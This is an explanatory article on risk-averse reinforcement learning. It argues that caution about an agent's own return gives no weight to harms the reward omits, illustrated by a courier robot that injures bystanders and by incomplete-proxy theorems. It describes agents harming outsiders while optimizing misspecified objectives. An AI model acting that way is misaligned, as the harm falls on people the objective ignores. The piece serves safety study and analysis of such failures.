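# Harms omitted from the reward, and why an agent's risk aversion over its own return leaves them unpriced

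## What does a risk-averse agent measure, and what can its reward leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total of numerical rewards. The designers decide what earns a reward. The standard method seeks the highest average total, which can mean accepting a small chance of disaster for slightly better typical results. Risk-averse reinforcement learning, often called "risk-sensitive", gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Researchers have applied it in medicine, finance and transport, where the harm from a rare failure can far outweigh the benefit of a good average.

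"Bad" here means only a low total of the rewards that the designers wrote down. If no reward term covers injury to a passer-by, an injury doesn't change the total, and a cautious agent has no more reason to avoid it than a reckless one. Much of the confusion comes from using "risk" for both danger to the agent's score and danger to the people around it.

### Decision process, policy and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives either one action or a set of probabilities over actions for each state.

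One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The return, written G, is the sum of the rewards in that episode:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

Many papers multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a distant reward counts for less than an immediate one. For short tasks, the plain sum is enough.

Because the next state is partly random, the return G is random too. The same policy may return 10 on one run and 0 on the next. Standard reinforcement learning ranks policies by the mean, E[G], and ignores the rest of the distribution. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a case where this looks wrong. One policy reliably returns 5, while another returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher mean, 5.5, but a designer might well prefer the first.

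To get the sure 5, the designer replaces the mean with a risk measure, a function that turns the whole distribution of G into one number, which is lower when outcomes are bad or uncertain. The agent then maximizes that number. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) show the effect of changing only this measure on a small grid with six possible destinations, where the more distant ones pay later and are therefore discounted more. An agent that maximizes the mean heads for a nearby cell that pays 70 or nothing with equal chance. With moderate risk aversion, the best destination is a cell that pays 40 or 10, and with stronger risk aversion, it is one that pays a guaranteed 20.

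The designer generally can't get the same caution by adjusting the rewards and leaving the agent to maximize the mean. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards attached to single steps cannot reproduce the preferences of an agent that is risk-averse about its total return. So risk aversion determines how the agent summarizes the distribution of returns, while the reward function determines which events count toward the return, and a designer can get the risk aversion right but the reward function badly wrong.

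### Three measures of a risky return

The most popular measure of the bad tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.05 it is the average return in the worst 5% of cases. Let q_u(G) be the u-quantile of the return, meaning the smallest value x for which G is at most x with probability at least u. Then, in the form that Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give:

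$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(G)\,du$$

*Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) uses a common, simpler formula for CVaR, the mean of G given that G does not exceed its α-quantile. This equals the average over the worst α fraction of cases when returns vary continuously, but the two can differ a lot when returns have only a few possible values. Suppose the return is 0 with probability 0.02 and 20 otherwise. The worst 5% of cases consists of the 2% at 0 and another 3% at 20, so CVaR is (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 20) / 0.05 = 12. The 5% quantile is 20, so the simpler formula averages over every case and gives 19.6.

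For costs and harms, where larger numbers are worse, CVaR averages over the upper tail instead. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way in a constrained MDP, a decision problem that keeps a cost signal separate from the reward and limits that cost.

A variance penalty subtracts a multiple κ of the return's variance from its mean:

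$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(G), \qquad \kappa > 0$$

CVaR depends only on the tail, whereas the variance penalty depends on overall spread. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) gives this difference as a reason to prefer variance in manufacturing, where engineers already think in terms of process variability. But the variance penalty counts returns above the mean against a policy just as it does returns below the mean. For example, an even chance of 5 or 15 is never worse than a sure 5, but its variance is 25. With κ = 0.3, it scores 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the agent chooses the sure 5.

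Exponential utility is the oldest of the three in this field; Howard and Matheson brought it into MDPs in 1972. It passes each return through a concave curve before averaging. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) writes the curve as

$$u(G) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\beta G}\right), \qquad \beta > 0$$

and the agent maximizes E[u(G)]. With β = 0.1, a fall in the return from 5 to 0 loses about 3.9 units of utility, while a rise from 5 to 10 gains only about 2.4. Converting the average utility back into units of return gives the entropic risk measure, which ranks policies identically:

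$$\rho_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right]$$

As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean. Large values of β can cause numerical problems because the quantities the algorithm handles may grow exponentially with β.

In the choice that Skalse and Abate describe, the sure 5 scores higher than the gamble under all three measures at ordinary settings, but the margins differ widely. The gamble scores 0 under CVaR at the 5% level, about 2.5 under a variance penalty with κ = 0.1, and about 4.1 under the entropic measure with β = 0.1. If the settings are weak enough, the gamble scores higher. With κ below about 0.017, for instance, the variance penalty is smaller than the gamble's half-point advantage in the mean.

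The designer also has to decide when to apply the risk measure. A static objective applies it once, to the total return of the episode, while a recursive objective applies it at every step, to the return still to come. Under either objective, a "high-risk" state is one where future reward is at risk. Mortensen and Talebi point out that a static objective may let the agent pass through such states as long as the risk of the whole episode stays under control, and that a recursive objective tends to produce more caution, sometimes too much.

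Each of these measures is law-invariant, meaning that its value depends only on the probability distribution of G. An agent that maximizes one therefore needs an estimate of that distribution, and distributional reinforcement learning is the standard way to get it. Ordinary value-based methods store the mean future return for each state and action, while distributional methods store a description of all the returns that might follow. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses a common description, a list of N quantiles that each represent an equal share of the probability. The algorithm learns these quantiles by using the fact that the return from now on must have the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state onward. After each step of experience, it adjusts the stored quantiles slightly to bring them closer to meeting this condition. With a hundred quantiles, the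 average of the lowest five approximates CVaR at the 5% level. Théate and Ernst needed to change only how the agent selects actions, replacing the mean with a weighted sum of the mean and a tail measure. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is a book-length treatment of the theory. Even a precise estimate covers only G, so an event that changes no reward has no effect on it.

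### Harm outside the reward

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car whose designers tested it carefully for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. On a wet day, without any malfunction, it drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. The car minimizes travel time and its model doesn't include splashing, so driving fast through puddles is optimal.

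The soaking is an omitted harm (H), meaning damage that people care about but that enters neither the reward nor any recorded cost. An agent may observe a harm that its reward omits, and in that case better cameras would not help. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall and still have no information that the scratch is undesirable.

Designers can add a penalty to the reward for a harm they foresee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designers could penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the others zero value, so an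 agent that maximizes it may do major damage for a tiny gain on the task.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an omission from the reward is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system. For example, a warehouse robot that never leaves the warehouse doesn't need a penalty for damaging aircraft.

The terms "side effect" and "externality" are close to "omitted harm" but mean different things. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. The broken vase is a side effect, and so is the clean strip of floor where the box dragged the dust away, which nobody minds. An externality, in economics, is a gain or loss that one party's activity causes for others and that no payment between them reflects. The textbook example of a negative externality is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours'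 washing.

Amodei and colleagues write that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which is what really matters: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They expect the proxy to be useful because people have usually arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so an unplanned change is more likely to be for the worse.

Side effects are an imperfect proxy for harm to outsiders. If a robot breaks its own operator's vase, that is a side effect and quite possibly an omitted harm, but no outsider has lost anything. An agent can also harm outsiders without causing a side effect. Suppose a firm tells a purchasing agent to buy the entire local supply of a medicine, and patients elsewhere go without as a result. Buying out the supply was the task itself, so a rule against side effects, read literally, would allow the purchase.

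Some earlier methods for avoiding side effects considered only how an action changes the agent's own future abilities. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) build on the remark about externalities by instead adding the expected future returns of others to the agent's reward, with one weight on the agent's own reward and another on everyone else's returns. Setting the second weight to zero gives the ordinary agent, which ignores its effect on others. They also note that the same change may be good for one party and bad for another, so a phrase like "the effect on the environment" can hide a conflict between people.

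An affected party is anyone whose welfare the agent's actions change, including people who never dealt with it. Private risk is the spread and bad tail of the agent's own return. External risk is the spread and bad tail of outcomes for affected parties other than the agent and its operator. The same policy produces both risks, but they can differ. If the designers subtract reward for every collision with a pedestrian, the two overlap, because part of the external risk also appears in the return and affects a measure such as CVaR. The return still omits the harm to pedestrians who get soaked.

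### A courier with two routes

Suppose a firm's courier robot must choose between two routes for each delivery. The reward is 10 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. The route through the market always gets the parcel there on time, but with probability 0.05 the robot does 100 units of harm to a bystander. Neither the reward nor any cost signal includes this harm. The detour harms nobody, but it makes the delivery late with probability 0.05.

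| Route | Probability | Outcome | Return G | Omitted harm H | G − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.95 | On time, no injury | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Market | 0.05 | On time, bystander injured | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Detour | 0.95 | On time, no injury | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Detour | 0.05 | Late, no injury | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes, for simplicity, that one unit of harm offsets one unit of return. Real cases rarely have such a common unit, and Saisubramanian and colleagues list its absence among the obstacles to trading a task off against its side effects. The firm bears the uncertainty of the detour, which is private risk, while the bystander bears that of the market route, which is external risk. With the harm counted, the market route is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average, and the detour is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

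## Why does caution about the return give an omitted harm no weight?

If we count the bystander's injury, the courier's detour is worth 9.5 on average and the market route only 5. But the robot chooses by the return alone, and the market route returns 10 every time. No degree of risk aversion about the return can make the robot account for the injury, because a risk measure takes only the return as its input.

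### Equal distributions get equal scores

CVaR, the variance penalty, the entropic measure and the plain mean are all law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the distribution, or "law", of the return. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, write any such measure as a function Ψ that assigns a number to each distribution. Law invariance is standard in the field. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines risk measures on distributions, which makes them law-invariant, and *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2024) makes law invariance one of the two defining properties of the measures it studies.

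Write 𝓛(G^π) for the distribution of the return under policy π. The agent picks the policy with the highest Ψ(𝓛(G^π)). Suppose policy A harms nobody and policy B injures people, but both produce the same distribution of returns. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(G^A) = \mathcal{L}(G^B) \;\Rightarrow\; \Psi(\mathcal{L}(G^A)) = \Psi(\mathcal{L}(G^B)),$$

and the agent has no reason to prefer A. Neither the size of the harm nor its probability matters. On the market route, we could raise the harm from 100 units to 10,000, or its probability from 0.05 to 1, and the route would still score 10. It makes no difference either whether the harm comes with the agent's best returns or its worst. When two policies tie, the choice between them depends on how the program happens to break ties.

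Now suppose B earns 0.01 more than A in every outcome. Adding a constant to every outcome raises the mean, the variance-penalized mean, CVaR and the entropic measure by that constant. B therefore scores 0.01 higher, and the agent chooses B however much harm B does. If the harm had even a small weight, a large enough harm would outweigh the extra 0.01, but its weight is zero.

The argument assumes that the harm does not change the distribution of the return. If hitting a bystander also made the parcel late, the robot would lose 10 units of reward, and a cautious robot would avoid the collision for that reason, as it would any other harm that also reduced its reward.

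A measure without law invariance wouldn't help the bystander on the market route. Even if a designer gave extra weight to the scenarios in which the robot hits somebody, the return is 10 in every scenario, so the weighted average would still be 10.

Planning for the worst case also gives the bystander's injury no weight, because the worst case is the one that is worst for the return. Latha and colleagues study robust decision problems, where the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly and prepares for an opponent who sets them, within limits, to make Ψ as low as possible. Suppose the chance of injury in the market could be anything from 0.01 to 0.5, and the chance of a late delivery by the detour anything from 0.05 to 0.2. More frequent injuries don't lower the robot's score, but more frequent late deliveries do, so the opponent sets the chance of a late delivery to 0.2. The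 detour's worst-case mean falls to 8, and the market's lead grows from 0.5 to 2.

Law invariance is a form of impartiality when the distribution covers the welfare of a whole population. Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, apply similar measures to a planner who decides which people should receive a treatment such as job training or college admission. Law invariance there amounts to anonymity, because the planner ranks distributions of welfare without regard to who ends up at which level. An agent's return covers only one party's results, so the same property gives outsiders no weight.

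### Caution applied at every step

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, explain the appeal of recursive objectives, also called nested. They want assessments to be time-consistent: if two plans cost the same today, and tomorrow's assessment will rate the first no riskier than the second whatever happens, then today's assessment should do so too. Under a few mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has the nested form

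$$\rho = Z_1 + \rho_1\Big(Z_2 + \rho_2\big(Z_3 + \dots + \rho_{T-1}(Z_T)\dots\big)\Big),$$

where Z₁ to Z_T are the costs at successive steps and each ρ_t is a one-step risk measure. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a similar result from earlier work, that the only time-consistent measures are those that iterate static ones.

The argument from equal distributions doesn't carry over directly to nested risk measures, because two policies with the same distribution of total return can get different nested scores if their uncertainty resolves at different steps. *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* (2019) accordingly treats nested and law-invariant measures as separate classes. It also claims that most, if not all, measures of a process's inherent randomness depend on the sequence of rewards. An omitted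 harm is not part of that sequence, so these measures give it no weight.

The equations that Ruszczyński and Zhang use to compute the best policy show why. They work with costs, so lower values are better:

$$V_T(x) = r_T(x), \qquad V_t(x) = \min_a \big\{\, r_t(x,a) + \sigma_t\big(x,\, P_t(x,a),\, V_{t+1}\big) \big\}$$

Here r_t(x, a) is the cost of action a in state x, P_t(x, a) gives the probabilities of the next states, and σ_t turns the uncertain value of the next state into a single risk-adjusted number. The calculation starts at the end of the episode, where the value of a state is just its cost. At each earlier step, the value is a cost plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state. None of these terms includes the omitted harm, so we could attach any amount of it to any transition without changing the values or the resulting policy.

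The function σ_t may vary with the state, so a designer could make the robot far more cautious near people than elsewhere. Even this would change nothing on the market route. The robot will deliver on time whether or not it hits the bystander, so both possible next states have the same value. Extra caution matters only when those values differ, because the coherent measures that Ruszczyński and Zhang use return a constant unchanged at any level of caution.

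### The courier's two routes under each measure

The market route's certain 10 scores 10 under every measure, while the detour's score falls as the robot becomes more cautious.

| Objective | Market | Detour | Market's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 10 | 9.025 | 0.975 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.2, in units of return | 10 | 8.61 | 1.39 |
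| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The detour's variance is 10² × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75, so a penalty of 0.1 per unit of variance subtracts 0.475 from its mean return. For exponential utility, the table lists the entropic measure, which is −(1/0.2) × ln(0.95e⁻² + 0.05) ≈ 8.61. CVaR at 5% averages the worst 5% of detours, which are exactly the late ones, and these return 0.

Ruszczyński and Zhang's "mini-batch" measure follows the same pattern. In one version, the agent samples a small batch of possible next states, scores the action by the worst of them, and averages the result over many batches. With two samples per batch, the chance that neither sampled delivery is late is 0.95² = 0.9025, so the detour scores 9.025. With ten, it scores about 6, which is about 4 less than the market.

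Greater caution also widens the lead within each measure. With a variance penalty κ, the lead is 0.5 + 4.75κ. With CVaR at level α, it is 0.5/α for α from 0.05 to 1 (the plain mean), which gives 1 at α = 0.5 and 5 at α = 0.1.

To make the robot take the detour, a bonus has to exceed this lead. Suppose the designer suspects that the market is dangerous and adds a flat bonus for every detour. For a risk-neutral robot, anything above 0.5 is enough. Under CVaR at 5%, the bonus has to exceed 10, which is the full reward for an on-time delivery. Making the robot more cautious to protect passers-by would therefore make it harder to steer away from them.

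In this example, more caution strengthens a harmful choice, but it doesn't have to. All of the private risk is on the harmless route, and all of the external risk is on the route that is certain for the robot. If the late deliveries were on the market route instead, caution would favour the detour and spare the bystander, even though the reward still left out the injury. An invented example can't show how often real tasks resemble each case.

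### An incomplete objective in a world without chance

The courier's choice depends on chance, but an agent can neglect what its objective omits even when nothing is uncertain. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, each of which people value. A state s lists the level of every attribute. Human utility U(s) rises with each level. So does C(s), which measures resource use, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute i also has a minimum level, b_i. The designer gives the robot a proxy utility Ũ that covers only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise Ũ as far as it can.

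Their Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions. It shows that if the state settles at some point s\*, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at s\* some unmentioned attribute k is still above b_k. The robot can lower k slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute j slightly without breaking the constraint. The proxy doesn't depend on k and rises with j, so the new state has a higher proxy utility than s\*. The robot would therefore not have stopped at s\*, which contradicts the assumption.

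Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result isn't surprising and that the final state may not even be a bad one, since an attribute's minimum could be quite tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which people end up badly off. First, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum. Under these conditions, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility down to u or below, and u can be as low as we like provided the minimum is low enough. Without compactness, the robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

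Compactness is plausible when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, it holds if the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute rises.

The main example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly while the proxy keeps rising. Utility eventually drops below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

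Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system moves resources evenly from the first pair to the second, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.07 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is modest here because the minimum is zero, and Theorem 2 guarantees a severe loss only where an unmentioned attribute can fall much further.

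Making this robot risk-averse has no effect on where it ends up. Skalse and Abate describe the standard construction in expected utility theory, which passes an existing utility function through a concave function f. If f is also strictly increasing,

$$f(\tilde U(s)) > f(\tilde U(s')) \iff \tilde U(s) > \tilde U(s'),$$

so the same states maximize both functions. Concavity changes how an agent ranks gambles, and this model contains no gambles. The transformed proxy f(Ũ) is itself a continuous, strictly increasing function of the same J attributes, so both theorems cover it as they stand. The other measures change nothing either, because a certain quantity has zero variance and its CVaR is the quantity itself.

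If we added chance to the model, a concave f might keep the robot out of extreme states where the proxy was hard to predict. This would help people only by luck, and the robot would still seek extreme states where the proxy was predictable.

The remedies that do work in the model deal with the unmentioned attributes themselves. If the robot holds them all at their starting levels, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The human can also watch the world change and revise the proxy at regular intervals. This is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes no resources and works slowly enough for the human to react.

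### How much a safe objective would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a designer would need to put into an objective to keep a very capable agent safe. In their model, the designer's true reward r\* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and an outcome may be an entire history of events. The agent receives a proxy reward r̂, fixed in advance. It then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

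Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The "contemporary value" V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is an untrained humanoid robot, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The "primordial value" V̄ is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment and competently maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect the primordial value to be far lower, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target. They place a safety threshold V† between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic.

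Their Theorem 1 gives the least information that a proxy must carry if the agent is to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, in bits. For each outcome, a capable agent could bring it about with some reliability, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins with the stated probabilities of heads, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify roughly 1/p alternatives.

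The bound can be large or small depending on these inputs. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues consider far more extreme values. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

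The result also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about a nearly identical one. Theorem 2 relaxes this by letting groups of similar outcomes share a reward, but the groups are still independent. The result also assumes that the designer can't revise the proxy after the agent starts learning, and Marklund and colleagues expect continuous updating would do better. They leave open whether the danger applies to systems that are trained with reinforcement learning and then deployed with fixed parameters, since these don't explicitly optimize a reward once deployed.

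The theorem is about an agent that maximizes expected proxy reward, but it extends to one form of risk aversion. An agent with exponential utility maximizes the expected value of u(r̂), where u is a fixed increasing function. So u(r̂) is another proxy, and it carries no more information about the designer's wishes than r̂. If a risk-neutral agent would need a billion more bits of information to be safe, this agent would too. CVaR and variance penalties aren't averages of a fixed function of the outcome, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

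Penalizing the agent for departing from a harmless default policy is a different kind of caution, and it does help in this model. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that under a mild condition, for any limit on the information in the proxy, there is some proxy and some strength of penalty with which the agent does better than V₀. Unlike risk aversion about the return, the penalty restrains the agent however high or certain its return would be. But the theorem only proves that a suitable combination exists, so a designer would still have to find it.

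### Is risk aversion at fault?

A critic could reply that every objective gives no weight to the harms it omits. The risk-neutral courier also goes through the market, so the problem is the missing reward term. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) supports this diagnosis, noting that methods for safe reinforcement learning can still lead to arbitrarily undesirable policies if the objective is misspecified. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that penalizing every harm by name is impractical.

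The critic is right about where the omission comes from, but the claim here is about what a designer gains by adding risk aversion to an objective that already has a gap. An omitted harm has zero weight whether κ is 0, 0.1 or 10. The designer gives up some average return for a steadier return. Harm to others may rise or fall as a result, but the objective gives the agent no reason to reduce it. Risk aversion about something other than the return could do more. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), for example, the agent plans cautiously under uncertainty about what the designer wanted.

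Risk aversion can also change which route the robot takes. Suppose the city charges the courier firm a toll of 1 for each trip through the market, and the firm deducts it from the robot's reward. The market route now returns a certain 9. A risk-neutral robot takes the detour, which averages 9.5, and nobody gets hurt. With a variance penalty of 0.1, the robot still takes the detour, which scores 9.025 against the market's 9. But the detour scores only 8.61 with exponential utility at β = 0.2 and 0 with CVaR at 5%, so under either objective the robot goes through the market. The reward omits the harm to bystanders in all of these cases, including the risk-neutral one. By switching from the risk-neutral objective to either of the last two, the firm gives up half a unit of average return per delivery and exposes bystanders to an expected 5 units of harm.

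## Whom does "safe" protect in safe reinforcement learning?

When the firm in the toll example switches its courier robot to CVaR, late deliveries stop, and the firm could fairly call the robot safe. But the robot now injures somebody in the market on one trip in twenty, so the people there would not call it safe.

"Safe" can correctly mean either protected from harm or unlikely to cause it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) quotes a dictionary definition that includes both senses: "protected from or unlikely to cause danger, risk, or injury". Money in a vault is safe in the first sense, and a well-tested medicine is safe in the second. A learning agent can likewise be safe from loss, meaning that it avoids damage to itself and its operator, or safe for others, meaning that it avoids damaging anyone else. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata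 and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) quotes a different dictionary's definition, "not in danger or likely to be harmed", which covers only the first sense.

### Definitions since 2008

In a 2008 paper by Hans and colleagues, an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state, but later surveys disagree about what made a state unsafe. According to Gu and colleagues, people label the states. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reports instead that Hans and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. The difference matters to a bystander because a person can label a state unsafe when the courier robot has just hit somebody, but a reward threshold can't single that state out if the robot earns the same reward of 10 whether or not it hits anyone.

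Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, looked at exploration, the stage when an agent tries unfamiliar actions to learn what they do. Most exploration algorithms assumed that an agent could get from any state to any other, so no mistake was final. That is false of most physical machines, since a crashed helicopter can't fly home. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call an exploration policy π_o "δ-safe" if the operator could recall the agent at a random time T and some return policy π_r would bring it back to its home state s₀ with probability at least δ:

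$$\Pr\big(\text{agent reaches } s_0 \,\big|\, \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta$$

The probability includes the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, so a single return policy has to work in all the environments the agent considers possible. A way back doesn't help if the agent doesn't know which way it is. Moldovan and Abbeel explain why they don't simply list the unsafe states. In one of their counterexamples, two policies pass through the same state, but one is safe at δ = 0.8 and the other is certain to end up somewhere it can't leave.

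Whether this definition protects a bystander depends on what the state describes. If s₀ records only the courier's position at its depot, the robot can always get back from the market, even after hitting somebody. But suppose the state also records whether the bystander is unhurt, and any injury is permanent. If the firm recalls the robot at the end of a trip through the market, the chance of getting back to s₀ is then 0.95, so a safety level of 0.9 permits the trip and one of 0.99 forbids it.

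García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". They divide the methods into two branches. One changes what the agent optimizes, using a worst-case criterion, a risk measure or a constraint. The other keeps the objective but changes how the agent explores, using prior knowledge, a teacher's advice or an estimate of risk.

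This definition doesn't specify whom to protect, and the rest of the survey mentions harm to both the agent and others. García and Fernández introduce the subject with situations where "the safety of the agent is particularly important", such as those involving expensive robots, and their examples of error states are helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies. They also warn that random exploration may injure "external entities", but these come last in their list. Their earlier paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, also puts outsiders last, in the phrase "the learning system (or any other system)".

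Amodei and colleagues (2016) classified accidents differently, by where the design process went wrong. Side effects come from a wrong objective, such as one that leads a cleaning robot to knock over a vase to save time, so they persist even if the agent learns perfectly from unlimited data. Safe exploration concerns agents that have the right objective but don't yet know enough to pursue it well. A robot that tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet, for example, may have the right objective but not know what will happen. The mop could damage the robot, the wiring or a person nearby, so this classification doesn't separate accidents by who or what is harmed. It does place harms omitted from the reward under wrong objectives, because a method for safe exploration, in this sense, assumes that the objective already counts harm to everyone.

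Recent surveys treat safety more broadly. Gu and colleagues describe actions that are unsafe for the robot or for elements of its environment, and list the safety of the agent, the environment and humans as separate concerns. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four uses of "safe" in the literature: performing consistently, keeping within constraints, having an objective that matches the true one, and accepting human intervention. Their own definition extends the 2015 definition by requiring the right objectives and a way for people to intervene.

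Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, return to a narrower definition, in which the agent maximizes reward while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment. They report that constrained MDPs have become the prevalent formalism in recent years. Since a constraint can limit almost anything, this definition fits both meanings of "safe" without requiring either.

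Researchers have mostly studied danger to the agent. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examined 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022 and found 178 "risk factors", meaning dangerous or undesirable features of a task. It classified 148 of these as mainly affecting the agent, 10 as affecting other people, robots or agents, and 20 as affecting objects or the environment. Most of those 20 seem to be risks in managing software projects. The second most common type of risk was the "death state", where something, usually the agent, "dies", for example by falling into a hole, and the agent so fails at its task.

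The count of 148 probably exaggerates the neglect of outsiders, because Villalobos-Arias and colleagues classified most costs and constraints as affecting the agent, even though a constraint can represent harm to anyone. But their formal definition of a risk factor does exclude harms omitted from the reward. An outcome is a risk factor only if its utility (the immediate reward plus the value of the next state) is lower than that of another possible outcome of the same action, or if it is unexplored and its utility falls below a threshold. A late delivery on the courier's detour is therefore a risk factor, but hitting the bystander isn't, under any threshold that an ordinary on-time delivery would meet.

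### Whose loss does the variable record?

Any method meant to make an agent safe limits some variable, and we can ask whose losses that variable measures. One test is to imagine an action that badly hurts an outsider but changes nothing for the agent or its operator. If the variable stays the same, the method protects that outsider only by coincidence.

| Method | Variable it limits | Whose loss it records | Does it keep the courier out of the market? |
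|---|---|---|---|
| Risk measure on the return | Spread or bad tail of G | Only losses that the reward counts, usually the operator's | No, because G is always 10 |
| Unsafe states set by a reward threshold | Reward at a single step | The same losses as the reward | No |
| Unsafe states labelled by people | Visits to the labelled states | Anyone the labellers had in mind | Only if they labelled the market, or hitting somebody, as unsafe |
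| Cost constraint | Expected total of the recorded cost C | Anyone whose harm adds to C | Only if C counts injuries and the limit is strict enough |
| Safety filter | Actions that would break a set limit | Whoever each limit is meant to protect | Only if a limit covers bystanders |
| Human intervention | Actions that the supervisor overrides | Anyone the supervisor notices and cares about | Only if the supervisor foresees the danger and minds it |

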